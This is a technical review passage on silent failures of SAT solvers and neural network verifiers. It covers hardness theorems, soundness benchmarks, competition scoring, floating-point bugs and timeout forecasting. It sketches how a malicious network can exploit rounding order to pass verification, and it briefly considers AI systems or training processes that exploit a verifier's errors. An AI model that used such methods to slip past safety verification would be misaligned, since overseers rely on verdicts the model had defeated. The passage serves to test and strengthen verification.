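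The search also looked for slow runs, not wrong answers. The method accepts any reproducible measurement as its score, so someone could use it to look for silent failures if they could recognise one. That search would probably be harder, because a right-or-wrong verdict, unlike a running time, doesn't show whether the optimiser is getting closer to its target.

### A theorem about fast solvers

*If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that if P ≠ NP, an efficient algorithm can, in principle, generate formulas on which any given fast SAT program errs. The algorithm takes the program's code and a polynomial limit on the program's running time. For infinitely many lengths n, it outputs at most three formulas, and the program is wrong about at least one of them.

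The proof uses the program to find its own mistakes:

1. Wrap the program in the self-reduction from the section on hardness proofs, which sets one variable at a time. The wrapped program answers "satisfiable" only when it holds a satisfying assignment. If the original program answers "satisfiable" but the search for an assignment then breaks down, the wrapper returns the one to three formulas at the point of breakdown. The program must be wrong about at least one of them.
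2. Write a formula Φ that expresses the statement "some satisfiable formula of length n exists for which the wrapped program finds no assignment". This is possible because the program is fast, so a formula of manageable length can describe its whole run. If P ≠ NP, Φ is satisfiable for infinitely many n, since otherwise the wrapped program would be a fast method for SAT.
3. Run the wrapped program on Φ. If the search breaks down, output the formulas it returns. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", output Φ, because that answer is wrong.
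4. If the wrapped program finds an assignment for Φ, the assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x on which the wrapped program fails. Run it on x. Either the search breaks down, which again yields formulas to output, or the program wrongly calls x "unsatisfiable".

The generator doesn't identify which of its formulas the program gets wrong, but choosing among them at random gives a source of instances on which the program errs at least a sixth of the time, for infinitely many n. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised the corresponding figure for randomised programs to almost a third. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives a generator, called a dreambreaker, for programs that search for assignments. It outputs a formula that the program reports as unsatisfiable together with an assignment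 that satisfies it, so anyone can confirm the error.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* that if P ≠ PSPACE, similar generators exist for every PSPACE-complete problem whose instances can be padded to a greater length, including planning. They found this counterintuitive because such a generator presumably can't check that its own instances are hard. They also showed that, under plausible conjectures, some hard problems in NP have no such generator.

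None of this gives an attacker a practical tool. If the program takes nᵃ steps, the generator's time bound is n^(d·a²) for some constant d. A solver that runs for one second executes about a billion steps, and a formula describing them all would probably need billions of clauses. The "infinitely many lengths" also might not include any that someone would use.

The theorem doesn't make silent failure inevitable either, because it concerns programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit. If a solver instead outputs "unknown" when its time runs out, and its other answers are always right, the same construction, with "unknown" treated as "no", produces only instances on which the solver outputs "unknown".

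If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a fast heuristic that does well on every source of instances that a fast program could imitate. Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that heuristics for NP-hard problems will always be tied to specific distributions. This matters little when the instances come from nature or ordinary engineering. A chip designer's formulas, for example, don't depend on the weaknesses of the solver that will check them. An optimiser or adversary that can run the solver repeatedly is much more like the theorem's generator. But the generator needs more computing time than the solver, so the theorem doesn't cover a weaker adversary.

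### When training shapes the instances

If developers keep only the networks that a neural network verifier passes, the share of those that are unsafe depends on the process that produced the candidates as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier passes every safe network and wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 unsafe ones. If half of the candidates are safe, about 0.1 per cent of those that pass are unsafe. If only 1 in 10,000 is safe, about 91 per cent of those that pass are unsafe. The share rises because the developers tested more unsafe candidates for each safe one, even though the verifier's error rate is the same and no network was designed to fool it.

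Selection affects visible failures differently. Developers who discard every network on which the verifier times out will tend to move towards designs it can handle quickly. Their timeout rate would fall, and a running-time model would correctly predict that the verifier will keep finishing in time, but the share of wrong passes could stay the same or rise. This prediction follows from the arithmetic of selection, but the experiments described here have not tested it.

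Training might do more than select, because it can adjust a network in response to the verifier's output. The closest evidence comes from the planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, which replaced working plans with failing ones that scored better in a learned simulation. Optimisation had moved the plans towards the simulation's errors. The bred SAT formulas show that a search guided only by timings can also find instances that a solver is slow on. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that fooled every verifier they tested, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary training against a verifier would produce such networks.

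The answer probably depends on how often the verifier wrongly passes a candidate and how much the training process learns from each attempt. If one candidate in a billion passes wrongly, and the verifier reports only pass or fail, 100,000 independent attempts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. The risk is greater if training maximises a number that the verifier computes, such as a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class wins. Training then rewards errors that inflate this number, and can increase them in small steps.

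An AI system that knew its verifier's code and wanted to pass would be even closer to the generator in the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that such a system could succeed at realistic sizes, or that training would produce one.

Developers can test for this kind of overfitting by repeating the check with seeds, settings or a verifier not used in training. In the experiments with bred instances, new seeds removed most of one instance's apparent hardness but almost none of another's. Passing the repeated check is therefore better evidence than passing the original, but the two checks may still share an error.

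## How do neural network verifiers give wrong verdicts?

Most neural network verifiers use a method that their developers can prove sound. They can still give wrong verdicts when the running program doesn't match the proof. The code may contain a bug, the tool may take a shortcut that isn't guaranteed to be correct, or the network may run on hardware that rounds numbers in a way the proof doesn't cover.

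A verifier tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every allowed input. Most of the networks described here are built from units that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is *off* when it outputs 0 and *on* when it passes z through unchanged. With the set of on units fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check whether any input violates the property. Verification is still difficult because n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

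### Turning a formula into a network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks to prove that verifying these networks is as hard as solving 3-SAT. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a version of the translation simple enough to follow by hand.

Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true. Each clause becomes one unit. For the clause *x₁ or not x₂ or x₃*, the unit is

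ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

Only the assignment x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 violates this clause, and it makes the unit output 1. The other seven assignments give a sum of zero or less, so the unit outputs 0. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units. So if every input is 0 or 1, y₁ equals 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

Fractional inputs would spoil this. If every input is ½, the unit above computes ReLU(−½) = 0, and so does the unit for any other clause with three literals. Every 3-SAT formula would then seem to have a solution. To rule this out, the network has a second output, y₂, which adds up

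ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the inputs. This expression rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It is zero only at the two ends, so y₂ = 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The verifier treats such an input as a counterexample, so SAT means the same for the network as for the formula.

A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast SAT solver. In the other direction, a list of the units that are on at a counterexample is a certificate that linear programming can check, which places the search for counterexamples in NP. The problem is thus NP-complete. (The original proof used a different condition to exclude fractions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that every number between 0 and 1 meets that condition, so it excluded nothing. The corrected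 condition repairs the proof.)

### Bounds and branches

Verifiers avoid going through all the combinations by computing bounds on the output. The expression above is itself a small network with two units,

t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that the property to prove is t(x) < 0.6. The property holds, because the largest value of t is ½. A verifier might prove it as follows:

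1. *Interval bounds.* The first unit lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Their difference is therefore at most 1, which is not enough.
2. *Linear bounds.* On this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(2x − 1) is never below the line (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting the second line from the first gives exactly ¾ for every x. This is better than 1 because it takes account of the fact that both units depend on the same x, but it is still not enough.
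3. *Branching.* The verifier splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on. If x ≤ 0, both units are off and t = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit equals x, and the second is never below (2x − 1)/2 = x − ½. Subtracting gives a bound of ½. Both branches are below 0.6, so the property holds.

Steps 1 and 2 are called *bound propagation*, because in a deep network the verifier carries the bounds forward from layer to layer. Repeating step 3 until every branch is settled is called *branch-and-bound*. The lower line in step 2 could have had any slope from 0 to 2, the slope of 2x − 1. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses gradient ascent to find slopes that give tight bounds.

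An error that makes a bound too tight can cause a silent failure, while one that makes a bound too loose only slows the verifier, because it has to split more branches. For example, the property t(x) < 0.4 is false because x = ½ violates it. If a bug raised the lower line in the second branch by 0.2, the bound there would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The verifier would then discard the branch that contains the counterexample and report UNSAT.

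### A test with known answers

Translating formulas into networks also provides test cases for verifiers, because the tester can generate formulas whose answers are known. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on SAT ReLU, a benchmark of 100 such networks. Half come from satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and between one and five times as many clauses as variables. The largest possible network has 700 hidden units.

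| Tool | Correct UNSAT (of 50) | Correct SAT (of 50) | Penalised results | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 0 | 41 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 0 | 82 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 33 | 57 |

PyRAT, nnenum and NNV often failed, but always visibly. An ordinary SAT solver would solve formulas of this size almost instantly, so the difficulty comes from the translation and from how these tools search.

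Unlike the others, SobolBox evaluates the network at a spread of sample inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer describes that verdict as high-confidence but unsound. However, its 33 penalties here may instead come from reporting SAT without a valid counterexample, which the competition also penalises. SobolBox probably wasn't answering UNSAT by default, because it got no credit on the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, where UNSAT would have been right.

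### What the scoring rewards

As in 2026, a correct verdict earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. An UNSAT verdict counted as correct unless some tool produced a valid counterexample.

If a claim of UNSAT has probability p of being penalized, its expected score is 10(1 − p) − 150p, compared with 0 for answering "unknown". Claiming UNSAT therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is below 1/16.

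Here p is the probability of being caught, which can be much lower than the probability of being wrong. If a claim is false with probability q, and some rival refutes it with probability r when it is false, then p = qr. On a benchmark where rivals find a counterexample to a false claim only one time in twenty, p is at most 1/20. Claiming UNSAT would then raise a tool's expected score even if the claim were certain to be wrong.

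The published scores weaken the penalty further because they count a negative total on any benchmark as zero. One penalised result still reduced CORA's score to zero on a small benchmark where it had 11 correct results. But once a tool's total is below zero, further wrong answers on that benchmark don't lower its published score.

Nothing suggests that any team bluffed on purpose, but a tool with an unnoticed bug benefits from the same arithmetic. This happened in the 2023 competition, which included a benchmark of vision transformers, image-recognition networks that are difficult to verify. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances for which an attack could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the verifier Marabou reported that the property held on every instance, and no participant could refute any of these results. The result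 was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. In 2025 the best tool on this benchmark, α,β-CROWN, settled 125 of 200 instances.

### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such errors without relying on another verifier. They trained networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen in advance and to classify everything nearby correctly. A verifier that reports UNSAT for a region containing one of the misclassified inputs must be wrong.

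The two aims conflict, since training a network to be robust tends to remove the planted mistakes. The training minimised the sum of two penalties. One pushed each planted input into the wrong class, but stopped once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead would have made the input easier for an attack to find. The other came from *adversarial training*, which repeatedly searches for misclassified inputs near each example and trains the network to classify them correctly. New corrections tended to undo old ones, so the researchers kept training on the inputs found in the last 300 rounds.

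Researchers built a benchmark for verifiers by trying to plant ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks. They then ran strong attacks on every network, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted input if the attacks found a counterexample in the region around it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, these were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input. The benchmark also contains ordinary instances with no planted counterexample, so a verifier cannot pass by always answering SAT (that a counterexample exists).

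| Tool | False UNSAT verdicts |
|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| α,β-CROWN, branching on units | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, branching on inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, branching on units | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, branching on inputs | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |

Nineteen of Marabou's errors were on vision transformers, which PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support. The other ten were on a network that uses the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, was at fault, but nobody has identified the exact cause.

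The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The bug affected networks with *average pooling*, in which a window slides over a grid of values and outputs the mean at each stop. The library always moved the window by its own width, so if a network used any other distance, the library computed bounds for a different network and gave no warning. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

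Running two verifiers as a precaution offers less protection if they share a library. On ten of the planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned a false UNSAT when both branched on units. Both verdicts relied on the same faulty bounds, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

No tool gave a false UNSAT on the 137 counterexamples in networks made only of fully connected and convolutional ReLU layers, which are the most common types. This might suggest that bugs survive mainly in rarely used features. But the 2025 competition included a new benchmark in the style of SoundnessBench, with 50 instances on a network of these common types, all of which had counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported UNSAT on 12 of them and CORA on 18. These two tools had made no mistakes on SAT ReLU. (Troxell and colleagues' benchmark tests the opposite case, with networks known to be robust.)

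### Counterexamples on the edge

In their first scoring of that benchmark, the competition's organisers counted all 30 of those false verdicts as correct, even though they also credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples on all 50 instances. They scored everything twice because they had discovered that an input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another that rounded differently. In the first scoring, a counterexample had to violate the property on their own machine, while in the second it could fall short of a violation by up to one millionth.

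Penalised results in the main part of the competition rose from 62 to 495. The table shows where the change was largest.

| Tool and benchmark | Points with no tolerance | Points with a tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| NNV, CIFAR-100 images | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| NeuralSAT, planted counterexamples | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA, planted counterexamples | 180 | −2,700 |
| SobolBox, classifying sentences | 6,950 | −54,170 |

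NNV went from first place to last on the image benchmark. It had reported UNSAT on 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples on 29. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 instances, which is also the number of penalties NNV received in the second scoring. The true number of errors may be higher, because the designers say that about 18 per cent of the instances, or roughly 36, have known counterexamples. If so, at least about 26 of NNV's 190 verdicts were false. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false verdicts.

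SobolBox had 21 penalised results on the sentence benchmark in the first scoring and 403 in the second. This lowered its overall score only from 593 to 529, because negative totals count as zero.

Neither way of scoring is clearly right. A counterexample that misses by less than a millionth may not exist on the machine where the network will run. But a tool that reports UNSAT claims to have proved that no violation exists, and a near miss at least shows that its proof had almost no room for rounding. The designers of the benchmark with planted counterexamples knew that every UNSAT was wrong, but the rules did not use that fact. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may take known answers as the truth, and that requiring proofs of UNSAT is a longer-term goal.

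### Proofs about numbers the computer does not use

Computers store most network values as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

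Programs that run neural networks routinely reorder sums, because the fastest order depends on the chip. The file that describes a network usually doesn't specify the order.

A malicious designer could exploit this. Let s be the result of the sum above, g(x) some harmful output, and K a number larger than g(x) can ever be. In exact arithmetic, s = 1, so the unit ReLU(g(x) − K·s) always outputs 0, and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove this. But on a machine that computes s = 0, the unit outputs g(x) whenever g(x) is positive.

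Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested with networks that exploit the order and precision of operations in this general way. They distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which means that the verifier's bounds hold for the exact output, from *practical soundness*, which means that the bounds hold for the output of the deployed program. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval bounds and related methods. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

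Rounding can break a property in an ordinary network too. Some networks use SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids, which take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

A user can guard against small errors like this one by having the verifier prove a stronger property, for example that the correct class's score is at least 0.001 higher than any other, rather than just higher. This would not help against the malicious unit above, because its designer can make the effect of a rounding error as large as they want by multiplying it by K.

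### Checking the code instead

The alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Software verifiers* do this for ordinary code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight of them on its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 C programs. The researchers established the right answers in advance, in some cases by trying every possible 32-bit input.

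These tools work only on tiny networks. ESBMC, the most successful of those that made no mistakes, settled 16 of 96 networks that encode SAT formulas. All 16 came from formulas with five or eight variables, whereas three network verifiers in the 2025 competition handled formulas with up to 100. The two sets of formulas are different, but they were translated into networks in the same way. The unsatisfiable formulas in NeuroCodeBench are also easy by design. The generator starts with the contradiction *x₁* and *not x₁*, then repeatedly replaces a clause *C* with two clauses, *C or y* and *C or not y*. One resolution step undoes each replacement, so every formula has a resolution proof with fewer steps than it has clauses.

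Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. Many resulted from mathematical functions such as the exponential. The C language doesn't define exactly how these functions round, and CBMC, the tool with the most false alarms, seems to let most of them return any value within a plausible range. It can then report a violation that depends on a value the function never returns. A user can expose such an error by running the program on the reported input, as the researchers did for some of CBMC's false alarms.

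Supplying a standard library's source code for the mathematical functions reduced CBMC's false alarms from 121 to 25, and those of another tool, Pinaka, from 82 to 5. But the number of unsafe programs that PeSCo passed as safe rose from 10 to 27. The original ten were all networks that encode satisfiable formulas, and PeSCo gave no correct verdicts on networks of that type.

A verifier can fail silently for a long time, as ESBMC did. The researchers, who also help develop ESBMC, ran its old versions on the benchmark. The 2022 version declared 584 programs safe, but 234 of them (40 per cent) were unsafe. The cause was a faulty implementation of *k-induction*, a general method for proving properties of programs with loops. The developers found the fault only after the first NeuroCodeBench was released in 2023. The 2024 version made no mistakes on the current benchmark and solved 162 programs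 correctly. The 2025 version solved 231 but declared ten unsafe programs safe. The 2026 version again made no mistakes, but solved only 114.

Almost all the wrong verdicts in the comparison of eight tools came within the first few seconds of a 15-minute limit, while the correct ones were spread more evenly. A very quick verdict from these tools therefore deserves more suspicion than a slow one, although many quick verdicts were right.

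## Can the failures of neural network verifiers be forecast?

Researchers can forecast many of a verifier's timeouts if they have already run it on many other inputs to the same network. They have barely begun to forecast wrong verdicts, partly because they seldom know the right answers for the instances that are hard for verifiers.

### Instances with known answers

Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem with VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks whose robustness follows from their design. The simplest of its nine methods starts the network with layers that map every allowed input to the same point, so the output is constant however complicated the rest of the network is.

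Another method uses pairs of units that cannot both be off. For an input x near x₀ and a list of weights w, the two units in a pair compute

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where γ is a small positive number. The two sums always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The score of the correct class is the larger output of whichever pair has the lowest, and every other class scores 0. The correct class therefore wins by at least γ on every input.

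Suppose γ is 0.1 and w·(x − x₀) ranges from −1 to 1. Each sum then ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so either unit can be off. A verifier that bounds the units separately must allow for both being off at once, which would produce a tie at 0. It can rule this out only by splitting the problem into cases, and the largest of these networks has 128 such pairs.

The exact-radius method starts from an ordinary small network. It solves a mixed integer program, with a binary variable for each unit, to compute r*, the size of the smallest input change that lets a wrong class score as high as the right one. The network is robust for any ε below r* and not for any ε above it. The example network from the previous section, t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), equals x between 0 and ½, so the property t(x) < 0.4 has an exact radius of 0.4 around x₀ = 0. It holds for ε = 0.3996 and fails for ε = 0.4004.

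Some of these labels are more certain than others. An exact radius is only as reliable as the optimisation program that computed it, and that program rounds its numbers. For 22 networks built from polynomials, the robustness label is based on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which found no violation but could have missed one.

### Five measurements of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues also propose a *Difficulty Profile*, a set of five numbers that can be estimated without running a verifier. Let μ(x) be the correct class's score on input x minus the highest score among the other classes, and let x₁, …, x_N be a sample of allowed inputs.

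- The *smallest sampled margin* is M = min μ(xᵢ). A small value suggests that a counterexample is close.
- The *interval gap* is G = (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower bound on the margin that interval bounds give, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large value means that simple bounds are very loose.
- The *unstable fraction* U is the share of units that could be either on or off, according to the interval bounds.
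- The *local-region count* A is the logarithm of the number of different gradients of μ in the sample, after scaling and rounding. It estimates how many differently sloping pieces the margin has.
- The *effective gradient dimension* d is the average over the sample of (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)²/(g₁² + g₂² + … + η), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the components of the gradient. If only one input affects the margin, d is about 1. If r inputs affect it equally, d is about r.

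For the example network with x between −1 and 1 and the property t(x) < 0.6, the margin is μ(x) = 0.6 − t(x). Sampling x at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 gives margins of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6, so M = 0.1. Interval bounds show only that t is at most 1, so L = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and G = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each of the two units can be on or off, so U = 1.

The interval gap depends on both how loose the bounds are and how close the property is to being violated. If the property is t(x) < 0.5001 instead, M falls to 0.0001 and G rises from 5 to 5,000, although the interval bounds on t are the same. The instance is no harder for a verifier that uses branch-and-bound, because splitting on the first unit still proves that t never exceeds ½.

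### Which instances time out?

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 constructed instances with a limit of ten minutes each. The table groups all runs without a verdict, whether the run timed out or the tool could not handle the network.

| Tool | Correct UNSAT | False SAT | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
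| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Some visible failures can be predicted without a statistical model. Marabou gave no verdict on any of the 57 attention and polynomial networks because it doesn't support them, which a user could learn by comparing each network's operations with the ones the tool accepts.

They also ran the tools, with a six-minute limit, on two benchmarks from the verification competition. MNIST_fc has 90 instances on networks that read handwritten digits, and oval21 has 30 on image-recognition networks. They then scored each part of the profile by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved instance. An AUC of 0.5 means the measurement doesn't help separate timeouts from solved instances.

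No single part is enough to explain the timeouts. For instance, the unstable fraction makes little difference to the timeout rate when the effective dimension is small. In one constructed family, the local-region count is zero and the effective dimension is close to zero, yet verifiers slow down or time out as the interval gap grows.

The profile also suggests why particular competition instances are hard. The last 16 instances of MNIST_fc have interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest, so loose bounds are probably the main obstacle. Seven consecutive oval21 instances have effective dimensions above 1,000, and no more than two of the five tools solved any one of them. Troxell and colleagues note that these dimensions are more than twice any in MNIST_fc, but part of the difference comes from image size. The effective dimension cannot exceed the number of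 inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for the small colour images used in oval21.

These explanations came after the runs. The study reports no test of whether a model fitted to some families of instances can forecast timeouts on a new family. The researchers also chose the five measurements after trying more than 20 others, typically dropping those that correlated weakly with running times or timeouts, so the five might do somewhat worse on new data.

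A separate experiment on polynomial networks shows that timeouts can begin abruptly. With five instances at each setting, α,β-CROWN proved all of them robust up to degree 16, but only four at degree 18, three at degree 20 and two at degree 22. Moving the allowed inputs closer to the point where the network changes its answer had a similar effect. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or of hidden units from 50 to 500, caused no timeouts. Successful runs averaged between 6 and 10 seconds at every setting, so their running times did not help predict the timeouts.

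### Making an instance harder without changing its answer

The parts of the profile often rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them causes a timeout. ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, could help. Troxell and colleagues describe it as making existing instances harder by turning stable units, which are always on or always off, into unstable ones.

Suppose that a unit's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on and outputs z. The same value can be written as

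z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The network's output is unchanged for every input, so the correct answer is also unchanged. But the network now has two units that can be on or off in place of one that was always on. The interval bounds on the result are still 1 and 3, while the straight-line bounds that many verifiers use are no longer exact. In this example, only the unstable fraction of the profile changes, so any extra running time must come from the added units.

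The method preserves the original instance's answer but does not determine what that answer is. If the competition's organisers have wrongly assumed that an instance is robust, the harder version will also be wrongly labelled robust.

### Stopping runs that will time out

A verifier's progress during a run can be more informative than measurements made beforehand. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained random forests to predict, every ten seconds, whether a run would finish within ten minutes. The forests use features of the instance, such as the initial bounds and the number of unstable units, and features of the search so far, such as the number of branches and the current lower bound on the margin. If the estimated probability of a timeout exceeds a chosen threshold, the method stops the run and reports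 "unknown".

They tested this on three verifiers and 11 benchmarks, each with a single network. At a threshold of 0.99, the method cut running time by 64 per cent on average. Among runs still going after ten seconds, it recognised 84 per cent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. The totals for α,β-CROWN show the trade-off:

| Threshold for stopping | GPU-hours | Solved instances lost, out of 5,785 |
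|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 326 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 160 |

The losses look small partly because verifiers solve many instances within ten seconds, before the method can stop a run. Among the harder instances, the share lost can be large. On one benchmark, the verifier VeriNet solved at most 15 instances after the first ten seconds, and the method stopped 8 of those.

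The savings also leave out the time needed for training. The method learns from runs that continue until they finish or reach the limit, and each forest in the experiment trained on four fifths of a benchmark's instances. At that ratio, someone with 500 instances to check would have to run 400 of them in full and would save time only on the last 100. The method is most useful for checking thousands of inputs to the same network.

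For all three verifiers, features of the search tree mattered most, and the number of unstable units mattered little. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time from what was known after ten seconds. Those predictions were good for some networks but worse than guessing the average for others, and the researchers judged that the results didn't generalise well enough to be useful.

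A wrong forecast from this method can't cause a silent failure. If the method stops a run too early, the user gets an "unknown" that more computing time would have avoided, and if it continues a run that won't reach a verdict, the user only loses time. The method also doesn't make the verifier's verdicts any more reliable.

### Choosing among verifiers

A user could try to pick the right verifier at the start instead of stopping a slow run. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight verifiers on 79 image-classification networks with 100 images each. They used default settings, as an ordinary user might, and allowed an hour per instance.

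No verifier was best on every type of network. Among the five tools that run on CPUs, VeriNet solved the most instances on ReLU networks for handwritten digits (1,799 of 2,500), and Neurify solved the most on ReLU networks for small colour images (915 of 2,500). At least one of the five solved each of 1,913 digit instances and 972 colour-image instances. Choosing the best tool for each instance would therefore have raised the number solved by about 6 per cent over the best single tool in each group, and might also have saved a lot of time.

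The tools differ more on the constructed instances. PyRAT solved all 14 instances built from paired units, while Marabou solved two. On the 31 exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT solved 27 and nnenum 24, while α,β-CROWN, the best tool overall, solved only 19. A forecast based only on an instance's family could therefore be enough to choose a good tool.

A user can avoid forecasting by running several solvers in parallel and taking the first answer. In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos did this with differently configured versions of the same mixed integer programming solver. They reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for the verifier MIPVerify and up to 10.3 for the verifier Venus. Different configurations suit different instances, so predicting the best one for each instance and running only that seemed to offer further gains.

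Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, tried to predict the verifier's running times from standard features of the mixed integer programs, but the predictions were not good enough to choose the best configuration. The same features predicted the verifier's answer with 98 per cent accuracy, though this figure excludes timeouts and so covers only instances that the solver could finish. Some of the accuracy also comes from one answer being more common. Kareem reports an F1 score of 92 per cent, which combines the rate of false alarms with the rate of misses. If that score refers to the rarer answer, about one instance in eight had that answer, and always guessing the other would have been right about 87 per cent of the time.

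A model that predicts the answer could be used to check a verifier with little computation. If the model predicts a counterexample with high confidence and the verifier reports UNSAT, the user has a reason to run a second tool. But the model was trained on a solver's verdicts, so if the solver makes the same mistake on many similar instances, the model will learn to repeat it.

### Do the same measurements predict wrong verdicts?

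Troxell and colleagues built all 225 instances to be robust, so these instances cannot show how often verifiers wrongly report UNSAT. The only possible wrong verdict was a false SAT, which happened in 8 of 773 verdicts. Many of these errors came from rounding on instances very close to the boundary, such as those with ε set to 0.999 times the exact radius. Eight errors, five from one tool, are too few to support a statistical model. The AUC scores compare timeouts with solved instances and do not measure whether the verdicts were right.

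The smallest sampled margin is a poor warning of rounding errors because random sampling is bad at finding the worst input. Suppose that 50 inputs affect the margin equally, and that the margin falls linearly from 1 at the centre of the allowed set to 0.001 at its worst corner. The smallest margin among 1,000 random corners would typically be about 0.54, so the instance would look safe even though it is within 0.001 of a violation. Verifiers that search for counterexamples use the gradient, which finds the worst corner immediately in this simple case.

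Troxell and colleagues found a false UNSAT only in a separate test, where they set ε above the exact radius. A bug in an open-source verifier, which they do not name, caused it. A classifier with several classes has a counterexample if *any* wrong class can overtake the right one. A preliminary routine in the verifier checked the wrong classes one at a time but returned only the result for the last one. If class 1 was the right class, and class 2 could overtake it but class 3 could not, the verifier could report UNSAT. The developers have since fixed the bug.

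The Difficulty Profile cannot predict this error. Swapping the labels of classes 2 and 3 makes the verifier check them in the opposite order, which corrects the verdict. But the swap changes none of the five measurements, because the margin depends on the nearest rival regardless of its label. The average-pooling bug described earlier likewise depended on how far the window moved at each step, which the profile doesn't record.

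A forecast of timeouts could mislead someone who used it to predict errors. The software verifiers tested in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gave most of their wrong verdicts within seconds, while more than half of their inconclusive runs ended near the 15-minute limit. Almost a third of the inconclusive runs also ended within seconds, which suggests that the tools were rejecting programs they could not handle.

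Test cases like those in VeriStress-GT and SoundnessBench can reveal bugs in a verifier before anyone relies on it. To forecast its remaining errors, researchers would need many wrong verdicts with known causes, but developers fix most bugs once they know about them. A model trained on errors from older versions of a verifier might therefore be poor at predicting errors in the current one.

### How large were the networks?

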